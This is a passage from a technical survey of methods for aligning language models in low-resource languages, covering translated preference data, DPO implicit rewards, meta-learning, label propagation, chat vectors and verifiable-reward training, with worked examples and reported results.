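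The best ranking may also differ by language. When Lee and colleagues ranked the poor answer in the target language above the good one in English, results with Llama-3 got slightly worse in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Bengali, but the Swahili win rate rose from 62.2% to 67.1%. If a model often switches to English, training it more strongly to stay in the target language may be worth some loss of answer quality. Because gpt-5-chat both translated the training data and judged the answers, some of the measured improvement could reflect a bias toward its own style of Swahili.

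### How much translation costs in quality

Developers of national models already rely on translation. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew models, reports starting from an English set of nearly 300,000 preference pairs and translating 150,000 of them with the project's own 24-billion-parameter model. The final mixture is half English and half Hebrew. The methods so far compare as follows:

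| Project | What the model compares | Where the choice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Responses written in the language | ChatGPT, after translation into English |
| Dang and colleagues (DPO) | A response written in the language and a translated one | A reward model |
| Pokharel and colleagues | A raw machine translation and its correction | A human translator |
| Lee and colleagues | Translated responses and their English originals | The English dataset, plus a rule about language |
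| *Dicta-LM 3.0* | Two translated responses | The English dataset |

The usual objection to translated preference pairs is that they teach the model translationese, the unnatural style of translated text. That risk depends on how the text is used in training. When the same software translates both responses in a pair, its stylistic quirks appear in both. DPO trains the model on the difference between the responses, so it provides little signal for or against the translated style.

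Training a model to reproduce translated answers is riskier than using DPO on its own responses. In *CroCo*, ordinary fine-tuning of a 9-billion-parameter European model on original English answers lowered its average English score by 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on translations of such answers lowered the Danish score by 5.3 points and the Italian score by 7.6, but raised the German score by 0.4. DPO on the model's own responses to the translated prompts never lowered a score by more than 1.3 points. CRPO's extra term is therefore a concern, because it trains the model to imitate translated winners.

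DPO can't cancel an error that affects only one response in a pair, though. If the translation drops a "not" from the winning response, the label is wrong, and no speaker is there to catch it. Such errors are most likely in the languages where translation software has had the least training text, and human comparisons are also hardest to buy in those languages.

Translated prompts reflect English speakers' concerns. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that contributors from the Global North and Western regions are over-represented in ShareGPT. A Somali herder's question about moving animals in a drought won't appear in the translated set unless someone asked it in English. The test questions usually come from English too, so a model can score well without being tested on local questions.

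A translated dataset also has less variety than its size suggests. Translating 10,000 pairs into 23 languages produces 230,000 pairs but only 10,000 different choices. Generating new responses in each language, as Dang and Lai did, avoids some of this repetition, but the questions still repeat.

The argument for translation is that most languages would otherwise have no preference data at all. Translation can supply tens of thousands of pairs in Indonesian, where HelpSteer3-Preference has about 170. Dang's results show that some of the benefit also reaches languages outside the training mixture. The similar everyday tastes in the Community Alignment survey lend some support to using translated pairs.

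For languages such as Indonesian, Korean and Hebrew, that reply is convincing enough to make translated pairs a sensible starting point. It is much weaker for Swahili and Bengali, where standard DPO on translated pairs lost every time to a model without preference training. A developer working in a similar language should run the same comparison before releasing a model, preferably with speakers of the language as judges. A few hundred prompts would be enough to reveal a loss as large as those in Bengali.

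## Reusing preferences learned in English, with few or no local labels

Instead of translating English preference data, a developer can train a model on it and then use that model to rank responses in other languages. The model that learns from these rankings can write the responses itself, so it never has to learn from translated answers.

There was some reason to expect this to work. According to Yang et al., Wu et al. (2024) and Hong et al. (2024) showed that reward models trained only on English comparisons can also rank responses in other languages. Those reward models were built on multilingual language models, which had learned the other languages in pretraining. Yang et al. calculated rewards from a language model that had already gone through DPO in English, instead of using a separate reward model.

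### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

The calculation comes from the objective behind DPO. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the average, over its own responses $y$, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Now define a model that takes the reference model's probabilities and raises them for responses with a high reward:

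$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for the reward into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$. That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

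As in the derivation of the DPO loss, the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to one prompt, so the first term is enough to rank them. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the DPO-trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This reward measures how much DPO raised the probability of a response. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and DPO raised response A's log probability from −95 to −80 and response B's from −60 to −55. B is still far more probable, but A has a reward of 1.5 and B only 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A would be preferred to B about 73% of the time.

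The formula recovers the true reward only if DPO training produced the best possible model, which real training only approximates. If all the comparisons were in English, the derivation also doesn't guarantee sensible rewards for Russian responses, so those rewards have to be tested.

### Ranking answers against an English prompt

Yang and colleagues started from a public 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO on UltraFeedback's AI-labelled pairs. They used Google Translate to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French.

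Take a prompt about keeping weevils out of stored maize, translated into Spanish. The model writes ten responses in Spanish. To score them, the researchers pair each response with the original English prompt, adding an English instruction to answer only in Spanish. The score is

$$R = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid p_\ell, x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid p_\ell, x_{\mathrm{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

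Here $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the English prompt, $p_\ell$ is the added instruction and $|y|$ is the length of the response. The researchers set the penalty $\alpha$ separately for each language so that winners and losers had about the same average length.

The researchers take the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, then put both back with the Spanish prompt for training. They do this for every prompt in all five languages, including English, and train the model with DPO and an extra loss term that makes the winners more probable. The improved model writes and scores new responses for a second round. Each round needs 150,000 responses to make 15,000 pairs.

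Yang and colleagues compared this score with three alternatives. One used the prompt in the language of the response. Another had the model translate the response into English before scoring it. The third was a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes in many languages. The table shows how often each score picked the same winner as GPT-4o.

| Scoring method | English | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
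|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the response's language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Implicit reward, response translated into English | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Reward model trained on multilingual votes | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first three methods are identical in English, which raises their overall averages. In the other languages, scoring translated responses did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. *Okapi* also translated responses before ranking them, but it used ChatGPT, which probably translates better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

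With only 100 pairs per language, the gap between 0.65 and 0.62 could easily be chance. The advantage of the English prompt over the other two implicit rewards is larger, and it also showed up in training. After one round, scores based on English prompts raised the length-adjusted win rate by 3.2 to 5.5 points in every language. Prompts in the response's language raised it by 4.1 points in French but hardly at all in German, and scoring translated responses worsened results in every language except English.

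A label that is right 65% of the time provides about 0.07 bits of information, a little over half as much as the 70% label in the earlier calculation. But generating these labels takes only computing time, so a developer can produce thousands.

### Half of the gain came from English alone

Yang and colleagues evaluated the model by having GPT-4 compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A win rate below 50% therefore means the model is weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, not that training made it worse. The length-controlled figures use a statistical model to remove GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

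| Stage | English | Average of the other four | Average of the other four, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.3% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| After DPO on English pairs | 17.4% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| After round 1 | 26.4% | 20.7% | 15.5% |
| After round 2 | 31.4% | 25.2% | 17.5% |

The two rounds raised the average win rate across all five languages from 13.71% to 26.43%, a gain of 12.72 percentage points. With length controlled, the gain was 5.97 points. Responses became about a third longer despite the penalty, so length probably explains a good part of the 12.72-point gain. Scores on translated multiple-choice tests stayed about the same, so the gain didn't come with a loss of knowledge.

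As the second row of the table shows, DPO on English preference pairs alone raised the length-controlled win rate in the other four languages by 6.3 points. The two later rounds added another 6.5 points. A developer with no data in Spanish or Russian could therefore get about half of the benefit from a model tuned only in English.

Spanish, Russian, German and French all have plenty of pretraining text. Yang and colleagues ran the method again with English, Thai, Bengali and Swahili, and reported these win rates without length control:

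| Language | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Thai did as well as the European languages. Bengali's score more than tripled but stayed far behind, and Swahili's rose by less than three points. The method can only choose among responses the model has already written, so if all ten Swahili responses are poor, even the best of them is a poor example.

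Even so, this compares well with DPO on translated pairs, which lost to ordinary fine-tuning in both Bengali and Swahili in Lee and colleagues' experiments. One of their starting models was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two studies used different judges and opponents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model learns more safely from its own responses than from translated ones.

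### CroCo and the language of the prompt

In *CroCo* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested that idea directly. They translated 20,000 English instructions into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had a model write 64 responses to each one. A reward model trained on English preferences, but built on a multilingual language model, scored them all. The pair for each prompt is then

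$$y_w = \text{the response with the highest reward}, \qquad y_l = \text{the response with reward closest to } \mu - 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 rewards. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 6, the loser is the response with a reward nearest to −2. The very worst of 64 responses would usually score a little lower, and it may be so broken that the model learns nothing useful from avoiding it. Earlier work on English had found that a loser near this point trains the model better than the one with the lowest reward.

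The researchers trained two models, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Aya family, and compared each one's open-ended answers with those of its starting version, controlling for length. With a Qwen model as the judge, win rates across the seven languages ranged from 53.8% to 58.4% for the trained EuroLLM and from 55.5% to 66.3% for the trained Aya model. With Magistral as the judge, the trained EuroLLM still won in every language, but the trained Aya model's win rate was only 49.3% in Danish and 47.4% in English, so at least some of the improvement depends on the judge.

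To test whether a model needs to learn from its own responses, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on pairs of responses that the Aya model had written. The gains on a set of standard language tests were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, while EuroLLM's largest gain with its own responses was 3.6 points. The Aya model is smaller, so its weaker responses could account for some of the difference.

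They also trained EuroLLM separately for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and the Qwen judge preferred the trained version in all four languages. Irish is in class 2 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, so the method has worked in at least one language with few labelled datasets. All 14 languages in the study are European and use the Latin script.

The language of the prompt mattered a great deal during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained on all the languages together, the winner and loser in a pair could be in different languages. They tried putting the prompt in the winner's language, the loser's language, or a language chosen at random. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's test scores, in points.

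| Language | Prompt matches winner | Random | Prompt matches loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

The losses make sense because pairing a French prompt with a preferred response in German and a rejected one in French teaches the model to answer French questions in German. Italian instead shows a large gain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of Italian tests, whose results vary widely.

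This is consistent with the advantage of English prompts in Yang's experiments, which used the English prompt only to score responses and then trained on the prompt in the response's own language. Together, the two results suggest ranking responses with the English prompt and training with the local one.

It is less clear that the prompts need translating at all. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on only English prompts and responses, then tested it in the six other languages. By their published figures, training in each language did better in four of them, but by at most 0.4 points in German, French and Dutch. The fourth was Italian, where it raised the score by 3.6 points while English-only training lowered it by 0.7. Across the other five languages, English-only training did slightly better on average.

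### A better starting point for 100 local pairs

Some projects can afford a few local comparisons. At $7.50 per sample, as in the earlier example, 100 samples would cost $750 in wages, but ordinary DPO learns little from so few pairs.

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, looked for a starting model that could learn more from them. They used model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, a general method for training a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Here each language is a task. If $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the DPO loss in language $\ell$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, MAML minimises the average over the training languages of

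$$\mathcal{L}_\ell\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_\ell(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the model after one training step of size $\alpha$ in that language. So MAML looks for parameters that work well after a little more training, even if they don't work best right away.

The algorithm takes a batch of preference pairs in, say, Catalan and updates a temporary copy of the model. It measures the copy's loss on a fresh batch of Catalan pairs and calculates which change would reduce it. It does the same for other languages, then applies the average change to the original model. After this stage, the developer trains the resulting model on the 100 pairs in the target language with ordinary DPO.

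A toy example with one parameter shows how this differs from mixing the languages. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ in one language and $2(\theta-1)^2$ in another. Minimising the total gives $\theta = 0.8$, close to the second language's ideal value of 1 because its loss is steeper. But the steeper loss also lets the model adapt to the second language faster. With a step size of 0.2, MAML gives $\theta = 0.2$. After one step in each language, the combined loss is 0.064 from this starting point, compared with 0.208 from 0.8.

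The method can also train a reward model, which the developer then adapts to the target language and uses for reinforcement learning. For the DPO version, Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using 100 pairs in the target language. The first started from the MAML model, the second (a multitask baseline) started from a model trained on the same other languages in the ordinary way, and the third used no preference data from other languages. The table shows win rates against the untrained model for a very small Gemma model (270 million parameters) after training on Romance languages.

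| Target language | MAML | Multitask | Target pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| French | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |

The paper's main result is an improvement in win rate of up to 33.4% over baseline methods. Multitask training is the fairer baseline because it also used the other languages' data. MAML beat it by 8 to 21 points in the five languages from other families, but by less than one point in French. With the larger BLOOM model (7.1 billion parameters), MAML beat multitask training by 1 to 5 points in French, Catalan and Romanian. With 40,000 local pairs, multitask training of BLOOM did better than MAML in all three languages.

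An experiment with BLOOM also tested whether the training languages need to be related to the target. With French as the target, training on Romance languages worked no better than training on a group containing Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or one containing Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This is encouraging for languages without well-resourced relatives, although French is a much easier target than most such languages.

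Lin and colleagues drew these pairs from *Okapi*, whose rankings came from ChatGPT. They evaluated the results with a reward model trained on the full set of preference data. The experiment therefore shows that MAML can learn ChatGPT's rankings from 100 examples. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well with 100 judgements from Kannada speakers, who may disagree with one another more.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

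A model can generate as many unlabelled response pairs as a developer needs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used about 500 labelled pairs to label 50,000 more.

 Their method relies on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

The developer first runs the model on each labelled response and records the activations in its middle layers at the last token. A small classifier called a linear probe then learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. For a vector of activations $h$, it computes

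$$f(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the number $b$. For each unlabelled pair, the response with the higher value of $f$ becomes the winner. The developer then trains the language model on all 50,000 pairs with DPO or a similar method.

This works because pretraining alone makes the activations of preferred and rejected responses differ on average, so the probe only has to find the direction of that difference. The probe picked the preferred response in 75% to 79% of pairs in one English dataset and in 58% to 62% in another, HH-RLHF, where human annotators agreed with one another only about 63% of the time.

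Galatolo and Beloucif also asked the models directly which response was better. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of three datasets, although a probe on it reached 75% on one of them. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 90% on that dataset without a probe. Where a strong model's choices already match people's preferences, a developer may not need the probe.

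The main baseline was DPO on the 500 labelled pairs alone. With HH-RLHF data and another model as the judge, the probe's labels gave better results than this baseline in four of five models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. The probe, still using 500 human labels, also gave better results than a baseline with 1,000 labels in four of the five models, but it gave worse results than a baseline with 2,500 in all five. So in most of the models, each human label used with propagation was worth roughly two to five used without it.

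The paper also reports that 500 labels can compete with 50,000 when training uses IPO, a variant of DPO meant to be less prone to overfitting. Those results are hard to trust because, in all ten comparisons on the two other datasets, IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost more often than they won against models trained on random labels. The choice of labels therefore can't explain IPO's success. The DPO results were more sensible. Models trained on the probe's labels beat those trained on random labels in most cases, but clearly lost to those trained on 50,000 original labels. Four human annotators confirmed that loss on a small sample.

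All of these training runs used English data. In other languages, Galatolo and Beloucif tested only the probe, which picked the preferred response 65% to 69% of the time in German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian and Japanese. For African languages, they gave the probe the simpler task of telling positive posts from negative ones. It was right more than 70% of the time in most of these languages and 58% to 60% of the time in Amharic. Nobody has yet used the whole method to train a model in a low-resource language.

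### Is a good answer in English a good answer everywhere?

Reusing English preferences assumes that the better of two answers is still better in another language. That assumption is safe for arithmetic but less safe when the right answer depends on where someone lives. Advice on storing maize may recommend a product that no local shop sells, and advice on a landlord dispute may rely on the wrong country's law. English comparisons also contain no information about how a Swahili speaker should address an older relative.

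The transfer from English to Spanish, Russian, German and French in Yang's experiments supports the assumption, but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4 favors the same kinds of answers as the English training data, it would report an improvement whether or not Russian speakers liked the answers. Few of the translated prompts covered topics on which local answers would differ, and Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

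M-RewardBench, which tests reward models in 23 languages, can't show whether they match local speakers' preferences either. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues used in *CroCo* scored 88.2% on it. But the test uses translated prompts and responses, and it counts the response preferred in the original as correct in every language, so a reward model could get a perfect score even if local speakers would choose differently.

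Galatolo and Beloucif used PRISM, a preference dataset that records where each annotator comes from, and found some evidence against the assumption. In a pretrained model, the activations of preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated for groups defined by location and age. Standard alignment training made this separation much weaker or removed it, but made the separation stronger on the usual English datasets. This suggests that training on mainstream preferences can make a model worse at recognising other people's preferences. However, PRISM is almost entirely in English, so it shows differences between groups of people, not between languages.

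The most direct test would repeat Yang's accuracy measurement with native speakers in place of GPT-4o. If speakers agreed with the reward on 65 of 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 9 points, small enough to rule out guessing. Reliably distinguishing 65% agreement from 60% would take around 1,500 pairs for each scoring method. Some of the prompts should be written by speakers. If the reward did well on translated prompts but not on theirs, the preferences learned in English would be failing on the questions people have.

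Low agreement could also mean that speakers disagree among themselves. To separate the two, researchers could show the same pairs, professionally translated, to several people in each language. Suppose a share $p$ of English speakers and a share $q$ of Swahili speakers choose response A. Two English speakers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, two Swahili speakers with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and one of each with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Subtracting the mixed agreement from the average of the other two leaves

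$$\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2}{2} - \big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If 80% of English speakers and 60% of Swahili speakers choose response A, the squared difference is 0.04. If the average over many pairs of responses is close to zero, English preferences are a good substitute, even if individuals disagree a lot. The Community Alignment survey, which found similar everyday tastes in five countries, collected the kind of judgements this calculation needs.

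Like that survey, this measurement covers only the content of the responses. To test wording, speakers would have to compare the model's sentences with natural ones that mean the same thing. Paying ten speakers to judge 100 such pairs each would cost $2,500 at the wages in the earlier example, far less than collecting a full set of preference data.

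## Getting alignment from raw text and checkable answers

A language with no preference data may still have a few million web pages. Developers can continue pretraining a model on those pages, but the resulting model extends text instead of answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, they can transfer behaviour that another model learned in English, or reward answers that a program can verify as correct.

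### Adding one model's training to another

Meta released Llama 2 in two versions: a base model that had only gone through pretraining, and a chat model that had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the parameters of the first from those of the second. The difference records everything that the later training changed:

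$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{chat}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$$

The developer separately continues the base model's pretraining on local text, which gives parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{local}}$, and then adds the difference:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{local}} + \tau$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the chat model and 0.46 after local pretraining, its new value is 0.49. Doing this for the whole 13-billion-parameter model takes one addition per parameter and no further training.

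The sum may not work, because the method assumes that learning Chinese and learning to chat change the parameters in ways that don't interfere much with each other. To test this, Huang and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then compared the chat vector with ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses that GPT-4 had generated. GPT-4 gave scores out of 10 to the models' answers to 80 translated questions, and GPT-3.5 judged whether their answers to sensitive prompts were safe.

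| After pretraining on Chinese text | Score | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

In Korean, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with fine-tuning.

The results were worse with Chinese-LLaMA, a public Chinese version of Llama. With the chat vector added, it answered in Chinese on 65% of the general questions and 20.9% of the safety prompts. It gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the prompts about insults, but most of its safe answers must have been in another language, usually English. With half of the vector added, it almost always answered in Chinese, but it gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of the insult prompts and its general score fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

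Half of the vector worked well after fine-tuning on Chinese examples, with a score of 7.89 and nearly every answer in Chinese. If the same problem arose in a language without such examples, developers would have to choose between answers in the wrong language and weaker behaviour.

The two models also need the same architecture. When Huang and colleagues tried a Chinese model whose vocabulary was a different size from the chat model's, they had to leave out the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. Developers who add tokens for a new script would have the same problem.

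A chat vector's preferences all come from the people who compared answers for the original chat model. This makes the method very cheap, but it also means that no Chinese or Korean speakers helped shape those preferences or evaluated the results.

### Eighteen ways to build a Basque assistant

Basque ranks about 50th by size in Common Crawl, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) used only materials plausibly available for such a language. They started with a corpus of 4.3 million Basque documents, about 3.5 billion tokens, and Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. They used the chat version of Llama to generate a million English instructions with answers, then translated these with a version of Llama they had pretrained further on Basque.

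The researchers tried three starting models: the base model, the base model with extra Basque pretraining, and the chat model. Each could be trained on any combination of the Basque corpus, the English instructions and the Basque instructions, or on none of them. That makes 24 possibilities, or 18 after removing the redundant ones. One of the 18 was the unchanged chat model.

Basque speakers then compared answers on a public voting site. In 14 days, about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. They chose separately which answer had the better content and which had the better Basque, and gave an overall verdict when the two choices conflicted. A Bradley-Terry model turned the votes into scores:

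| Model | Benchmark average | Language | Content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 chat, 8 billion parameters | 50.8% | 783 | 766 | 722 |
| The same, with Basque text and both sets of instructions | 62.4% | 1,038 | 1,047 | 1,050 |
| Llama 3.1 chat, 70 billion, with Basque text and English instructions | 77.5% | 1,083 | 1,127 | 1,141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5% | 1,082 | 1,150 | 1,153 |
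| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 1,093 | 1,183 | 1,188 |

If these scores follow the chess-style scale that voting sites normally use, voters would prefer the adapted 8-billion-parameter model to the original about 87% of the time. The adapted 70-billion-parameter model wrote Basque about as well as the two commercial models of the time, but voters preferred the content of GPT-4o's answers.

The Basque corpus had the largest effect, raising the benchmark average by up to 12 points and the voting score by more than 300 in models with no other source of Basque. The starting model had the next largest effect, and versions built on the chat model consistently beat those built on the base model. Adding English or Basque instructions to the chat model and the corpus raised the voting score by nearly 100 points but benchmark scores very little. English instructions usually worked at least as well as Basque ones,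 and using both gave the most consistent results.

The model also learned new facts from the corpus. On questions about the Basque Country, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 45.0% to 65.6%, while the unadapted 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.5%. The larger model still scored higher on general trivia.

Starting from the chat model worked less well for Huang and colleagues. Their version of Llama 2 chat scored 6.46 after Chinese pretraining and then fine-tuning, below both versions with the chat vector. They concluded that the extra training had erased some of the model's ability to chat. Sainz and colleagues mixed instructions into the Basque text instead of adding them afterwards, which may have protected that ability. They didn't test a chat vector, so it is unclear which method is better for Basque.

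Some of the original model's safety training survived the adaptation. The 8-billion-parameter version built on the chat model gave unsafe answers to 24% of dangerous Basque prompts, compared with 44% for the version built on the base model. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests a test of about 25 prompts, so the difference could be five answers.

None of these models learned from Basque preferences. Sainz and colleagues used the votes only for evaluation, but released them for others to train on. The collection is more than three times as large as the French voting site's rates would predict for a language with a million speakers. The Basque organisers offered prizes for activity, but had to find and ban users who voted carelessly to win them.

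### Keeping Norwegian fluent with a clumsy judge

The Basque models learned partly from translated answers, which can teach a model to write text that sounds translated. Yang and colleagues and *CroCo* avoided that by training each model on its own responses, but neither asked native speakers whether the results read naturally. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) had native speakers judge this for responses in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian.

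The researchers started with NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model pretrained extensively on Norwegian. One training pass over the 1,000 English examples from *LIMA* taught it the format of a conversation. They then translated the prompts of No Robots, an English dataset with human-written answers, and had the model write eight Norwegian responses to each prompt. A judge model scored every response, with the original English answer as a reference.

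The update depends on how each response compares with the other seven. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If four responses score 6 and four score 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the advantages are about −1 and 1. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

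The judge outputs only a number, so the model never imitates the judge's Norwegian. As long as all eight responses are fluent, the model can shift towards the more helpful ones without learning unnatural wording.

Samuel and colleagues compared this model with NorMistral fine-tuned on machine-translated No Robots answers, and with the judge, Mistral Nemo, an instruction-tuned multilingual model. Five native speakers each compared the fluency of 300 pairs of responses. With ties counted as half a win, the model trained on its own responses won 67.5% of comparisons against the one trained on translations and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo.

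About a third of the comparisons between the two NorMistral models were ties, so the 67.5% corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses in 100 comparisons. Both models wrote good Norwegian, and the difference came mostly from occasional traces of translationese.

The five annotators needed 15 to 20 hours each, which would cost $1,125 to $1,500 in total at the $15 an hour used in earlier examples. Many projects can afford a similar check if they can find five speakers of the language.

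To see whether a better judge would produce more fluent answers, Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges. They measured fluency with a model trained to prefer corrected sentences over language learners' mistakes and original Norwegian over text translated into English and back. This scorer agreed with the annotators' majority choice 85.5% of the time. Four of the judges show the pattern:

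| Judge | Judge's reading comprehension | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |

Across all eight judges, the correlation between the judge's fluency and the trained model's fluency was only 0.067. But every judge scored at least 86% on Norwegian reading comprehension, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge understands the language poorly, which is much more likely in Somali or Dagbani.

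When Samuel and colleagues translated only the 1,000 introductory examples into Norwegian, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. Fine-tuning on the full set of translated answers gave a score of 85.7 with the best translation model and 68.2 with the weakest, so languages with poor translation software probably have more to gain from avoiding translated answers.

The method still needs a base model that already writes the language well, and the model has to learn that from the local corpus. The method takes its introductory examples, its prompts, and a reference answer for each prompt from English. A Norwegian response that differs from the English answer for good local reasons could lose points.

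### Writing a question for an existing answer

Another way to avoid translated answers is to find a good text in the language and work out what question it answers. *MURI* (Köksal, Thaler and colleagues, 2024) did this in 194 languages.

One example is a Persian passage about "heterotopia", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for certain unusual spaces. Software translated the passage into English, and a language model used the translation to write a matching instruction to explain Foucault's concept. The software then translated that instruction into Persian and paired it with the original passage. A model trained on this pair gets a machine-translated instruction as input, but the Persian text it learns to produce was written by a person.

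The texts came from Wikipedia and CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages. Köksal and colleagues removed duplicates, hateful content and instructions generated in the wrong language. They also removed instructions containing "summarize" or "translate", because these often referred to a text that wasn't there. About 1.72 million of 2.63 million sampled documents became usable pairs. Adding how-to articles and existing datasets brought the total to 2.23 million pairs in 200 languages, though 33 languages had fewer than 1,000 examples.

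These are examples to imitate, not comparisons. Each instruction has only one answer, so a model can't learn from them whether a shorter or more direct answer would be better.

An encyclopaedia article can also be a poor example of a conversational answer. Someone who asks how to store maize probably doesn't want five paragraphs on its history. Some of the web pages still contained advertisements, headers and footers, which the model would learn to reproduce in its answers. In a language where most online text is scripture, the method would mostly produce questions about scripture.

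Such examples can still be a useful starting point for training a model. After training on the dataset, the multilingual model mT5 won 59% of comparisons on open-ended tasks and lost 28% to mT0, an earlier instruction-tuned version of mT5. The dataset's answers come from local text, but an English-language model generates the questions people might have asked to get them.

### Puzzles with a known answer

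A program can check the answers to some questions, so nobody has to judge them. For example, a program that generates a puzzle from a template can also calculate the solution and compare it with the model's. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used such puzzles to train nine models with up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali.

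Like the Norwegian method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write eight answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point if it followed the required format and another half point if it showed its reasoning in the requested language. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if it met both conditions.

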